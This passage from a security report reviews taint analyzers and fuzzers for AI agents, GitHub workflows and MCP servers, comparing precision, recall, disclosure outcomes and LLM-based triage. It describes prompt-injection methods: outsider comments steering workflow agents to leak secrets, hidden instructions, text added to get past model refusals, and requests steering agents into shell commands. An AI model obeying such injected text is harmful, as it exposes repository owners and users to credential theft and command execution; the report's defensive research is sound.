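The largest drop in TaintAWI's column after it finds taint paths is from 496 cases to 85, and no case was removed because it was judged wrong. Other people had already publicly reported 153 of the cases, though nobody had fixed them. Of the 343 new ones, the researchers gave priority to 187 in repositories that had stars or at least one successful workflow run. The other 156 are apparently in repositories with neither, so close to half of the new flaws may be in projects that nobody uses. Of the 187 priority cases, 102 had no private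 channel for reporting a vulnerability, so the researchers asked the maintainers to set one up and didn't publish the details.

Maintainers confirmed or accepted 6% of the paths that TaintP2X reported and 5% of those that TaintAWI reported. These shares are low mostly because few findings reached a maintainer who answered. They are also nearly equal, even though the stated precision is 68% for TaintP2X and 96% for TaintAWI.

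#### Why the precision figures are not comparable

The difference between 68% and 96% doesn't establish that TaintAWI is the better analyzer, because the researchers judged the reports in different ways. Wang and colleagues read every report and asked whether an outsider could exploit the reported path under their threat model (their assumptions about what an attacker can do). They had also built the tool they were judging. He and colleagues don't explain who separated real paths from false ones in the ablation, or by what standard.

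TaintAWI and TaintP2X also assume different attackers. TaintAWI assumes a GitHub user who can open issues, send pull requests or post comments but can't change the workflow or the repository's settings. Almost anyone can do this in a public repository, so there is seldom doubt that an attacker could control the start of a path. TaintP2X assumes either a remote user who sends text to the application or a local attacker who plants text in files that the application reads. If the code is a library, whether such an attacker exists depends on the program that uses it, which someone else may not have written yet.

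The definition of harm affects precision at least as much. TaintAWI's reviewers count choosing the wrong label for an issue as harm. If they had accepted only the 307 cases that involve a shell command or tool call, TaintAWI's precision would have been 59% on the same reports.

Workflows are also easier to judge than programs. A workflow file usually shows the source, the prompt, the model's output and who may start the job, often within a page. In a Python application, the prompt, the check on the model's answer and the decision about who can log in may each be in a different file. This is why the run-time checks that caused some of TaintP2X's false alarms are hard to see.

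*Unsafe by Flow* shows how much the share of accepted findings can depend on the standard of review. Its analyzer, MCP-BiFlow, scanned 15,452 repositories of MCP servers and produced 549 groups of similar paths. In a first review, the researchers marked 278 groups (51%) as worth reporting. They then applied stricter disclosure criteria to the same output and confirmed 118 paths, equal to 21% of the original groups. The researchers caution against treating the gap between candidates and confirmed paths as a precision estimate.

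It rejected groups in the first review for reasons similar to those behind TaintP2X's false alarms. In 122 of the rejected groups, the user's input didn't control where a request went, and in 53 the destination was fixed or came only from the configuration. In another 21, a check in the code made a shell command safe.

### What a maintainer's reply can tell

Maintainers replied about 26 of the flaws TaintAWI found. They fixed 21, accepted 3 and only acknowledged the other 2, which were in OpenAI's labeling workflow and Google's Gemini example. Google later changed its example, so the count of fixes is slightly too low. Wang and colleagues state that the fixed or accepted cases affect 23 repositories with over 130,000 stars in total, but those figures include the two repositories whose maintainers only acknowledged the report. OpenAI's alone has about 75,000 stars. Without those two, the totals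 are 21 repositories and about 57,000 stars.

Maintainers accepted 24 of the 85 reports and are not known to have rejected any, so the share they would accept if everybody answered could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. For TaintP2X, with 7 confirmations from 40 reports, the range starts at 18%. Silence doesn't narrow either range, because maintainers who don't reply may think the report is wrong, may have abandoned the project or may not have read their mail. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to conclude that maintainers agree with 24 out of 26 findings, or 92%.

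In other disclosures, maintainers have often left real flaws unanswered or unfixed. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 53 publicly reported flaws in MCP servers, which they had checked for validity. Maintainers never responded to 3 of them, and responded to another 9 without fixing the problem. Fixes took 37 days on average, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. A study that counts replies soon after sending its reports will therefore miss some. Public reports like these also put more pressure on maintainers than private messages do.

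Vendors may acknowledge a vulnerability without fixing it. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes vulnerability reports about email agents sent to 67 vendors. By publication, 22 had acknowledged the risks and the reports had led to 16 CVE numbers, but the vulnerabilities were still unfixed. All four agent framework makers responded, compared with 18 of the 63 application makers.

A fix is imperfect evidence that an attack would have worked, because changing how a script quotes a model's answer takes only a few minutes and a maintainer may reasonably do it without trying the attack. A fix also doesn't always remove the flaw. Of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined, 4 left the server exploitable.

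## Confirming a path by running the application

Running the application tests a path more directly than a maintainer's reply, which is an opinion about whether an attack would work. The tester gives the application text that an attacker could write and records what happens at the sink. One run that ends in a harmful effect shows that the attack works, at least with the model and settings used. It also replaces the assumption behind the bridging rule with an observation.

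A run without a harmful effect is much weaker evidence than a run with one, because it tries only one of the values an attacker could choose. Most requests to an agent don't lead to a dangerous operation, so testers use static analysis to decide what to try.

### AgentFuzz: from a call chain to a request

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that cause a fault. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which fuzzes agents with requests in ordinary language.

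AgentFuzz starts by finding every call to a sink function in the agent's code and tracing the callers backward. The call chain often breaks off at the method that implements a tool, because the agent picks tools by name at run time. AgentFuzz can still use the partial chain, since class and method names usually describe what a tool does. From the chain `calculator → eval`, for example, a language model infers that the tool evaluates arithmetic and writes a request for a calculation.

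AgentFuzz sends the request, records which methods run, and gives the request a score:

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the methods that ran match the purpose of the target. D is 1/x, where x is the number of steps in the code between the closest point the run reached and the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses the same request or chain. A request with S = 8, x = 4 and a penalty of 0.7 scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1/4 − 0.7, or about 3.4. When x is at least 1, the distance adds at most 0.5, the same as one point of S, so the ranking depends mostly on the language model's rating. This suits agents, because the distance is unknown wherever the chain has a gap.

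AgentFuzz then revises the best requests. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code kept execution from reaching the sink, a constraint solver computes an argument that meets the condition, and AgentFuzz inserts it into the part of the request that supplied the old argument. Hooks in the running program detect whether a harmless test value reaches the sink.

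Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service, with GPT-4o as the model. The agents contain 828 calls to sink functions, and AgentFuzz spent five minutes on each. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 agents, with no false alarms. LLMSmith, which reports call chains without running anything, produced 342 reports on the same agents. Only 10 were real, and AgentFuzz had found all of them. When the researchers replaced the requests built from call chains with generic attack texts, AgentFuzz found only 19 flaws, so the static stage helps a great deal in finding flaws even though its chains are incomplete.

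#### What AgentFuzz missed

The paper gives AgentFuzz a recall of 97%, or 34 of 35 verified flaws, but that set of flaws comes almost entirely from AgentFuzz's own findings. A random sample of 83 sink calls where AgentFuzz had found nothing provides better evidence. The researchers read the code and judged that attackers could not control the input in 78 cases, that a strict check protected 4, and that 1 was a real flaw. If the same share holds for all the remaining calls, AgentFuzz missed about 10 flaws, and its recall is closer to 78%. Because this estimate is based on a single miss, the true number of missed flaws could be as high as 50.

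AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single request can trigger. It missed a flaw in Devika, which stores text from one request and passes it to the sink during the next. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a fuzzer for flaws that involve several tools in sequence. The fuzzer looks for tools whose inputs can influence a dangerous call, works out which other tools can lead to them, and then steers the agent through the sequence.

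#### From a harmless value to a harmful one

A harmless test value reaching the sink does not prove that an attack would work, because the model might pass on a harmless value but refuse a harmful one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the test values with harmful ones and checked each case by hand. All 34 flaws remained exploitable, although 14 required added text to get past the model's refusal or a safety instruction in the prompt, and 5 required escaping a restriction on the code the agent runs.

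### VIPER-MCP: reaching a tool server through an agent

An MCP server offers tools to agents, and its code may contain a path from a tool's argument to a shell. An attacker normally can't call the server directly, so they need an agent to choose the right tool and pass on the dangerous argument unchanged. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent will do both.

One case is bytebot, an agent that operates a computer through 16 tools. One tool writes a file, and the server inserts the file path into a shell command that runs with administrator rights, so a path containing shell syntax changes the command. Nobody could learn this from the tool's description, which mentions only a file path and the contents. The agent may also well choose a different tool.

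VIPER-MCP deals with such a case as follows:

1. CodeQL finds a data-flow path from an input to a sink. Its report gives files and line numbers, but not the name of a tool.
2. A second set of queries finds the function around the path and the tool that function belongs to.
3. A language model writes four requests in different styles that should lead an agent to use this tool.
4. An agent connected to the server carries out the requests, while hooks record what reaches the sink.
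5. A language model scores each request from 0 to 10 for choosing the right tool and from 0 to 10 for getting the value to the sink. If the agent did not use the right tool, VIPER-MCP next rewrites the framing of the request. If the agent used the right tool but the value fell short of the sink, VIPER-MCP changes only the value.

On 130 servers with known flaws, VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw in 120 with the second set of queries and in 85 without it. VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of these servers, so 120 out of 130 overstates its recall. Sun and colleagues attribute the 10 misses to types of flaw that the tool doesn't cover. If so, all 10 are among the other 63 servers, and its recall on those is 53 out of 63, or 84%.

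The researchers also scanned 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers and confirmed 106 new flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers. They counted a flaw only if the test had a visible effect, such as a changed file or the output of a command, and not if a value merely reached the sink. The paper doesn't report how many static alerts the scan began with, so the share that testing confirmed is unknown. The 106 flaws amount to about one for every 376 repositories, but the repositories without a confirmed flaw include servers with no path, servers with a path that the tests didn't confirm, and servers that may not have started.

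#### Tools that are meant to run commands

VIPER-MCP raised false alarms on 6 of 130 servers that two experts had judged safe. In each case the test reached a dangerous operation, but the server's purpose was to run commands or change files. Sun and colleagues don't count such behavior as a flaw, because the tool did what its developer intended.

Running the application can show that text in a request led to a command, but not whether this is a flaw. It is a flaw in bytebot's file-writing tool but normal use in an administration tool. Somebody has to decide what each tool should be able to do before interpreting a test result. That decision isn't always obvious from the outside. For example, the paper's list of CVEs includes a command injection in a server named `command-executor-mcp-server`. The injection may bypass a limit on which commands the server accepts, but the list gives only the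 type of flaw.

Excluding these servers doesn't make them safe to use. If a developer connects a shell tool to an agent that reads public bug reports, an outsider may be able to run commands. The mistake is in the connection, so a scan of the server alone won't find it.

The sample requests in the paper ask the agent directly for the tool and supply the dangerous value, as a user would. A user running the server on their own computer could often run commands anyway. The flaw becomes an attack when an outsider can supply the text, for instance in a document the agent reads. The study's threat model includes such text, but a successful direct request confirms only the part of the path from the request to the sink.

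### JAW: solving the guards and following the text

*Comment and Control* describes JAW, which tests GitHub and n8n workflows, starting from text that an outsider can write. Its static stage builds a graph of everything that can run after an event, including the code of the agent and of the actions a workflow calls, which is often in other repositories. Each edge has a guard (a condition that must hold for execution to continue) and a record of how the step changes the workflow's data.

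For a path with guards γ1 to γn, JAW asks a constraint solver whether an outsider can choose the fields x of an event so that

γ1(x) ∧ γ2(x) ∧ ... ∧ γn(x)

is true. Suppose a job runs only for comments on issues, and a later script continues only if the comment begins with `@gemini-cli`. The solver finds that both conditions can hold, and JAW creates a comment that begins this way. If the conditions contradict each other, it drops the path. If a condition depends on code that JAW can't interpret, it labels the path as unknown. TaintAWI also checks guards, but JAW's result is an actual event that a tester can send.

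The next stage runs a private copy of the workflow with made-up secrets. JAW puts a unique marker in each field the attacker controls and follows it through shell scripts, JavaScript and Python. It records each change to the text, such as shortening, escaping or insertion into a template. When the workflow sends a request to the model, JAW records which characters came from the attacker, whether they are in the system message or the user's message, and what surrounds them. In one of Google's workflows, the attacker's comment ends up in a section with a warning that its contents are untrusted.

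Static analysis can show that a comment reaches a prompt, but it often can't determine how the steps in between have changed the comment. If a step keeps only the first 50 characters, most of an attacker's instructions never reach the model. Dynamic tracking is also limited, because it follows the text only along the path that the test event takes.

JAW then searches for text that makes the agent do harm. It counts a secret as leaked if the made-up secret appears, in plain text or a common encoding, somewhere the attacker can read, such as a public comment. A false report of a leak in the model's output would not pass this check.

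#### Counts

The researchers collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 n8n templates. JAW successfully attacked 4,174 of the workflows (3.7%) and 8 of the templates. Credential theft is the most common effect among the published GitHub examples. *Comment and Control* doesn't report how many candidates entered or left each stage, so readers can't calculate what share of the static paths survived.

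TaintAWI's 496 confirmed cases also make up 3.7% of the workflows it scanned, but the match with JAW's figure is a coincidence. TaintAWI's sample contained only workflows that call a model, while the JAW study describes no such filter. TaintAWI's reviewers also counted an attacker's choice of label as harm, while JAW requires the agent to leak, change or request something on the attacker's behalf.

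JAW's threat model also covers attacks in which a maintainer starts the job. An outsider can hide instructions in a part of a comment that the page doesn't display, or change the text after the maintainer has approved it. TaintAWI drops a path if only maintainers can start it, so it would miss these attacks. The study doesn't report how many of the 4,174 workflows depend on a maintainer, but the possibility of such attacks suggests that a maintainer-only guard should lower a finding's priority rather than remove the finding.

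The 4,174 successes involve only 15 widely used actions, so they are weaker evidence about the method than 4,174 independent successes would be. The same is true of the copies of GitHub's summary template.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose each attempt against a path has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. A tester who makes 30 attempts has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of seeing them all fail. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better than this, because they learn from failures and can wait for a different model.

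VIPER-MCP's experiments show how much depends on who writes the tests. Sun and colleagues used five models in turn to write and refine the requests, and the same five as the agent under attack. All 130 servers had known flaws, so every failure was a miss:

| Model that writes the tests | Servers triggered, across the five agents |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83–88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70–80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71–75 |
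| Qwen3-235B | 20–29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to refuse to write attacks, so a tester who used only this model would have concluded that nearly all the servers were safe. But when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests and Haiku was the agent, the attacks worked on 83 servers. Haiku's reluctance to write attacks gave the servers little protection against attacks written by someone else. Changing the agent mattered much less than changing the attacker. For any given attacker, it made a difference of at most 10 servers.

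The JAW study gives further evidence of this. It compared JAW with two general methods for finding attack prompts on nine combinations of an action and a model, with up to 30 attempts each. JAW succeeded on all nine, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on two and an evolutionary search on three. Testing with either of those methods alone would have made at least six usable paths look safe. When the researchers withheld the conditions for starting the workflow, JAW succeeded on only one combination, which means many failed attacks may never have reached the model.

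A test can also miss harm that occurred, because its hooks detect only certain effects. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent use up resources such as memory, and which found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents. A test that monitors only calls to `exec` or a database would report nothing for these requests.

### A model's refusal and a guard in code

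A run can end without harm because the model refuses to call a tool or because the program rejects the model's call. A refusal depends on the wording of the request and the model's training, so it may disappear when the attacker rephrases the text or the developer switches models. It can also appear without any change to the code, as with old attacks on OpenClaw that newer models resist. A guard in code applies the same rule whatever call the model makes, and an analyst can read that rule.

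JAW separates these two reasons by testing the guards without relying on the model to make the tool call. It intercepts the model's response, substitutes its own tool call, and lets the agent's program handle the call as usual. If the program rejects the call, a guard in the code stopped it. If the program accepts a call that the model never makes itself, only the model's behavior or the wording of the prompt prevents that call.

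The comparison of attack methods shows the effect of both model refusals and restrictions in code. AutoDAN-Turbo got the model to make a dangerous tool call in four of the nine combinations but achieved its goal in only two. The evolutionary search got a dangerous call in six and achieved its goal in three. Restrictions in code apparently stopped the other dangerous calls. JAW got past those restrictions, for example because a list of permitted commands still included some that could read secrets. A guard in code is a better reason to drop a path than a refusal, but only if it covers every way to cause the harm.

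In the AgentFuzz study, researchers judged 82 of 83 sampled sink calls safe by reading the code, not from failed attacks. They found that users couldn't control the input or that checks admitted only harmless values, such as integers. An analyzer can end a path at a strict check of this kind. The report should record a model's refusal only as a note, with the model's name and version, so that a developer knows to test again after changing the model.

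### What it costs

Running applications takes far longer than analyzing their code:

| Tool | Unit tested | Static stage | Running and attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFuzz | Agent | Included in the next column | 3.5 processor hours |
| VIPER-MCP | MCP server | 1.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| JAW | Workflow | 52 seconds | 8 minutes of tracing, then under an hour of attacks in 90% of cases |

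AgentFuzz needed about two hours of computing for each flaw it found, and the language model cost at most $6.90 per agent on average. JAW's tracing stage cost an average of $0.62 per workflow. At JAW's average time and cost, tracing all 112,568 workflows would take 627 days on one machine and cost about $70,000, before any attack. The static stage avoids most of this by sending only workflows with a feasible path to be traced. TaintAWI's whole scan, which didn't run any applications, took about 12 minutes.

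These figures don't include the work of getting an application to run. The AgentFuzz researchers prepared each of the 20 agents by hand and specified where requests enter. JAW's testers had to copy repositories, create secrets and provide their own machines, since attacking the originals could have harmed real projects. VIPER-MCP automates much of the setup, but some servers need outside services that aren't available during a scan, so the static path may be the only evidence a developer gets for them.

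## What a taint path leaves unproved

A taint path means that data can get from a source to a sink, provided the analyzer has modeled the program correctly. It amounts to a vulnerability only if six further conditions hold:

1. An attacker can write the source and get the program to run on that text.
2. Some run of the program follows the whole path.
3. The model passes on enough of the attacker's influence.
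4. No sanitizer on the path removes the danger.
5. The sink has authority that the attacker lacks.
6. The effect breaks the policy that the application's owner or user intended.

All six must hold in one run, for one text. With C1 to C6 for the conditions, v for the attacker's text and r for a run of the program on v, a vulnerability exists when

there exist v and r such that C1(v, r) ∧ C2(v, r) ∧ ... ∧ C6(v, r).

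An attacker needs a single text that meets every condition on the taint path. Suppose a job runs only on comments that begin with `/summarize` and cuts each comment to 50 characters. One comment may start the job, and a longer one may get the model to write a harmful command, even if no comment within the limit can do both.

Most analyzers test only some of the conditions an attack needs to succeed. TaintAWI checks for guards, but Wang and colleagues concede that an attack on a path it reports may still fail because a secret isn't available, the workflow crashes, or a third-party action behaves in an undocumented way.

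A path can be impossible even in very short programs. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from a standard set of Java test programs, simplified here:

```
map.put("keyA", "a_Value")
map.put("keyB", request_header)
bar = map.get("keyA")
exec("echo " + bar)
```

The program stores the attacker's header in a map under one key but reads the value under another key. CodeQL and Semgrep report a command injection because they track whether the map holds tainted data, but not which key holds it.

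Sanitizers can lead an analyst to miss real flaws. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) describes a function that caps a number at a safe maximum, but only when a certain configuration option is on. An analyzer that ends the path at every such function would miss the flaw that exists when the option is off. It also matters whether the function rejects a bad value or returns a corrected copy. Rejecting the value stops the run, which protects every later use, but returning a corrected copy doesn't protect code that still uses the original.

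GitHub's Security Lab, which reviews CodeQL alerts on open-source projects, finds that many alerts about workflows are false alarms because the workflows run without special permissions or secrets, and an attacker who took one over would gain little. The other frequent causes of false alarms are workflows that the owner has disabled, inputs that can't carry harmful text, and reusable workflows that no privileged workflow calls.

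The intended policy is the hardest condition to check because it may not be written down anywhere. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defense against indirect prompt injection, classifies two cases with the same data path differently, depending on what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file that an attacker can edit, *AttriGuard* doesn't count the resulting action as an attack, because the user authorized the agent to follow the file. If the user only wanted facts from the file and the agent deletes an email because of its contents, that is an attack.

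### Four versions of one workflow

A company has a model help with support tickets:

```
1  ticket = read_ticket()
2  answer = model("Give a shell command to diagnose this problem: " + ticket)
3  shell(answer)
```

In version A, anyone can submit a ticket through a public form, and the command runs on a server that holds customer records. Each of the other versions makes one change:

- Version B lists three harmless diagnostic commands in the prompt and stops before line 3 unless the answer is exactly one of them.
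- Version C runs only on tickets that the company's technicians write themselves. They already have full access to the server.
- Version D runs the command in a sandbox, a container that the company creates for each ticket and then deletes. It has no network connection and no access to customer data, and the company offers it to customers as a place to try out commands.

In every version, text from the ticket passes through the prompt and the answer into a shell. A bare existential check, which ignores guards and doesn't recognize sanitizers, therefore reports all four:

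| Version | Path found? | Question that separates it from the others | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: free text into a shell | Yes | Can a ticket get the model to write a harmful command? | Probably, but only a test can confirm it |
| B: fixed list | Yes | Which values can reach line 3? | Three harmless commands |
| C: staff-only trigger | Yes | Who can write the ticket and start the job? | Only people who already control the server |
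| D: sandbox | Yes | What can the command affect, and did the company mean to allow that? | Only a temporary container, as intended |

The report is correct about all four data flows, but its precision in identifying vulnerabilities is at most 25%.

Existing tools could answer some of these questions. TaintAWI's check for guards would drop version C. An analyzer that recognizes the comparison with a fixed list would drop version B, though He et al. found that such run-time checks were one cause of TaintP2X's false alarms. Version D is harder, because the code shows that the command runs in a container but not that customers are welcome to run commands there.

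Each reason for dismissing a report can also stop being true while the path stays the same. If a developer adds `reset-password` to the list in version B, a customer can do harm just by influencing which command the model picks. In version C, a technician might paste a customer's email into a ticket, which puts an outsider's text in the model's input. Version D becomes dangerous if somebody gives the container access to a folder of other customers' files.

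### When an analyzer finds no path

A result of "no path found" covers only the routes in the analyzer's graph, so a single missing edge can make it wrong. The gaps in carriers, sinks and model interfaces described earlier can all cause this error. In version A, for example, line 3 might pass the answer to a library that starts a shell internally. If the analyzer's sink list omits that library, the analyzer won't report the path, even though the attack is as easy as before.

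The risk of missing a path grows with its length. If an analyzer handles each link correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds about 82% of paths with 10 links (0.98^10). At 90% per link, it finds about 35%.

Model interfaces are a particular weak point because new ones appear so often. Wang and colleagues identified an input for prompts in 453 of the 1,033 actions they studied, and an output that carries the model's text in 371. If an action's summary omits its output, the bridging rule can't pass the taint on. Some workflows start an agent with a command in a script instead of calling an action. The researchers collected their sample by searching for calls to actions, so it excludes workflows that use only such commands.

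A clean result is more reassuring when the analyzer has high recall for the type of flaw in question. Suppose 10 out of 100 applications have a flaw. With the 77% recall that TaintP2X had on known flaws, an analyzer would find about 8 of them and report the other 2 as clean. If the dangerous function isn't on its sink list, it would report all 10 as clean, so a clean result would be no evidence that the flaw is absent. A clean report is therefore more useful if it lists the sources, sinks and model interfaces that the analyzer covered.

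### Comparing two runs

Security researchers have a stricter definition of influence, called noninterference. Write P(u, x) for what a program does at a sink when the attacker supplies u and everything else is x. The program satisfies noninterference if

P(u, x) = P(u', x) for all u, u' and x.

The definition requires that the same thing happen at the sink in any two runs that differ only in the attacker's input. It compares runs, while a taint path is a chain of possible steps in one program.

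An analyzer can report a taint path when the source has no effect on the sink, or miss one when it does. The analyzers' graphs contain a path for the Java program above, but changing the header never changes the command, which is always `echo a_Value`. In the refund program discussed earlier, an analyzer that tracks only explicit flows finds no path to the payment, yet changing the customer's text can change whether the company pays. The absence of a path would establish noninterference only if the analyzer also tracked implicit flows and missed no source, carrier or sink.

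A model's randomness makes it harder to compare runs with different attacker text, because two runs can differ even when the text is the same. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which applies noninterference to the verdicts of security tests, explains that no single run can show a violation. Two runs can show one if the system is deterministic, but if it is random, the tester has to repeat the runs and compare how often each outcome occurs. The paper calls the difference between reruns with unchanged input the floor, and only a difference above the floor is evidence that the attacker's text influenced the outcome.

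Suppose version B picks `check-disk` in 60 of 100 runs on a ticket and in 55 of another 100 runs on the same ticket. The floor is then around 5 percentage points. If the customer adds a sentence and the workflow picks `check-disk` in 95 of 100 runs, the sentence almost certainly caused the increase. As with failed attacks, finding no difference doesn't rule out that the sentence has an influence.

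Noninterference doesn't separate the four versions correctly either. Version A violates it, but so do B and D, because a support workflow is supposed to respond to the ticket. Only version C satisfies it with respect to outsiders, because outsiders supply none of its input. A security test needs to distinguish influence the application should allow from influence it shouldn't.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) does this by comparing an agent with a reference agent that carries out the original plan unchanged. In one case, the plan is to pay one bill, but after an injection the agent pays the attacker and then the bill. The reference agent never pays more than once, so the extra payment goes beyond any influence the plan permits. The paper also considers a monitor that allows payments only to the user's known billers. Like the list in version B, this monitor limits what the attacker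 can gain but leaves the path from the email to the payment in place.

### Uses for reports that include false alarms

An analyzer's report can be useful for several tasks without proving a vulnerability, although some of those tasks need more than a taint path alone.

Over-approximation is most useful for deciding where to put guards. Suppose three ticket fields reach four sinks through the same job, which makes 12 paths. A condition on who can start the job covers all 12. If only three are exploitable, the guard is still in the right place, and nobody has to work out which three. This works when the guard adds little work. Requiring a person to approve every answer would be a lot of work to block a path that may be impossible.

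Ranking is useful too, because reviewers rarely have time to read every report. If 10 of 100 reports are real flaws, a reviewer who has time for only 20 and reads them in random order finds 2 on average. If 25 of the reports involve both a shell and a job that outsiders can start, and 8 of those are real flaws, reading 20 of the 25 finds about 6. This ranking depends on the source, the guards and the sink's authority, so a tool that records only the existence of a path can't provide it.

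A developer can also run the analyzer before and after each change to a program and look only at the differences. Old false alarms appear in both results and cancel out, while a new placeholder that carries a customer's text shows up as a new path. But a check that only tests whether a path exists would miss the most worrying change to version B, the deletion of the fixed list. Deleting it turns the workflow into version A, and the check reports the same path before and after. To catch this, the analyzer has to record the sanitizers and guards on each path and raise an alert when one disappears.

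### Using language models to dismiss false alarms

Another reply, supported by good evidence, is that a language model can read the reports and remove most of the false ones.

Li and colleagues built BugLens for this purpose and tested it on the Linux kernel. Suture, an existing taint analyzer, had produced 251 reports on device drivers in an Android phone's kernel, but only 24 of them were real bugs.

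BugLens first ignores every check in the code and assumes that the attacker can set the tainted value to anything. A language model judges whether such a value could corrupt memory or crash the system, and BugLens drops the report if not. For the remaining reports, the model works out what must be true for the program to reach the dangerous operation. It then collects the checks on the value, determines when each one applies, and decides whether a harmful value can still get through. Leaving the checks until this later step prevents the model from dismissing a report merely because the code contains something that looks like protection.

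This reduced the false alarms from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 bugs, raising precision from 0.10 to 0.72. In the sound drivers, which Li and colleagues studied most closely, the initial judgment alone removed 60 of the 98 false alarms, so most of the false alarms there involved an operation that is harmless whatever the attacker does, such as a timer calculation designed to overflow. Triage of 120 reports took about four hours and cost $8.62.

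Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners on 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a planted flaw and 1,325 without. Together, the scanners flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. They then gave the scanners' reports to three coding agents, each tested with three models. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, left 6.3% of the harmless programs flagged.

The agent often succeeded by checking whether a path was possible. In one program, the user's text reaches a database command only if (7 × 18) + 106 is no greater than 200. The agent calculated that the sum is 232, so the text never reaches the command. The researchers examined 256 cases that the agent got right and the same model without tools got wrong. In about half of them, the agent had read at least one file besides the test program.

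#### Real flaws that triage dismissed

The same combination of agent and model also dismissed 314 real flaws, or 22% of the vulnerable programs it analyzed. The rate was 2.4% for command injection, 1.1% for SQL injection and 0.4% for cross-site scripting, but 77% for weak encryption and 85% for weak hashing.

The low rates are encouraging for reports whose taint path ends in a shell or a database. But the agent dismissed 77% of trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes untrusted data with data that later code trusts. Judging such a case requires knowing what the later code assumes, much as reviewing a model-based workflow requires knowing which data its author meant to trust.

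On real software, the setups that removed the most false alarms also dismissed many real flaws. Xiong and Zhang took 50 CodeQL alerts from open-source Java projects, 31 of them false. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts, which leave out runs that didn't finish:

| Setup | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
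| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 with OpenHands removed 93.3% of the false alarms in real projects, the paper's headline figure, but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws. The sample is so small that even the cautious setup in the last row could actually dismiss up to about 15% of real flaws. One researcher labeled nearly all the alerts alone, and some of those labels may be wrong. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting agents suppress warnings automatically.

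BugLens's perfect record depends heavily on the language model. Li and colleagues ran the full procedure with six models on the sound drivers, which contain 22 of the 24 bugs:

| Model | Real bugs dismissed, of 22 | False alarms left, of 98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 2 |

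The researchers used o3-mini for their main results because it did best in this comparison, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on new code. A model's general reputation was a poor predictor of how well it did this task. Asked directly whether each report was a real bug, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dismissed only 1 of the 22 real bugs but left 51 false alarms. With the full procedure, it too readily accepted that a check made the code safe. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but a developer would have to test them on reports already known to be real bugs or false alarms.

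The count of 24 real bugs may also be incomplete. An earlier review, partly by hand, had confirmed 20 of them and wrongly dismissed the other 4, which Li and colleagues found by examining the reports that BugLens kept. Any bug that both the earlier review and BugLens dismissed would be missing from the count, and the recall of 100% doesn't account for it. Still, the 4 recovered bugs show that human triage is also imperfect. Two of them require a pair of tainted values to meet certain conditions at the same time, which is easy to overlook when following only one value.

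GitHub's account is the closest of the three to the workflows in this report because it covers alerts about code injection in GitHub workflows. A language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5, checks for the usual causes of false alarms one at a time and has to cite a file and line for each finding. People review the reports that remain. GitHub says the process found about 30 real vulnerabilities without running any exploits. The model sometimes listed only some of the events that start a workflow, or gave contradictory answers about whether those events give the workflow privileges, so the team moved those checks into ordinary code.

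GitHub doesn't report how many real flaws the process dismissed, so its recall is unknown. The process could plausibly dismiss real flaws because it throws out reports with missing or inconsistent information, such as when the model can't trace the input back to an attacker. These problems often indicate a false alarm, but a real flaw with a complicated path would look the same. The process also learns from the reasons people gave for dismissing earlier alerts in the same project, so one mistaken dismissal could lead to others.

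None of these three tests required the triage model to predict how another model would respond to an attacker's text. That response is the main unknown in version A, and the code doesn't show it. The scan that He and colleagues ran with TaintP2X is closer to version A, because every path in it begins with a model's output. Triage removed some real paths there too.

A safer arrangement is for the tool to keep the report and let the model lower its priority and record which condition fails. In version C, the condition fails because only technicians can write tickets. If the company later opens the form to customers, the tool can restore the report's priority, even though the code on the path hasn't changed.
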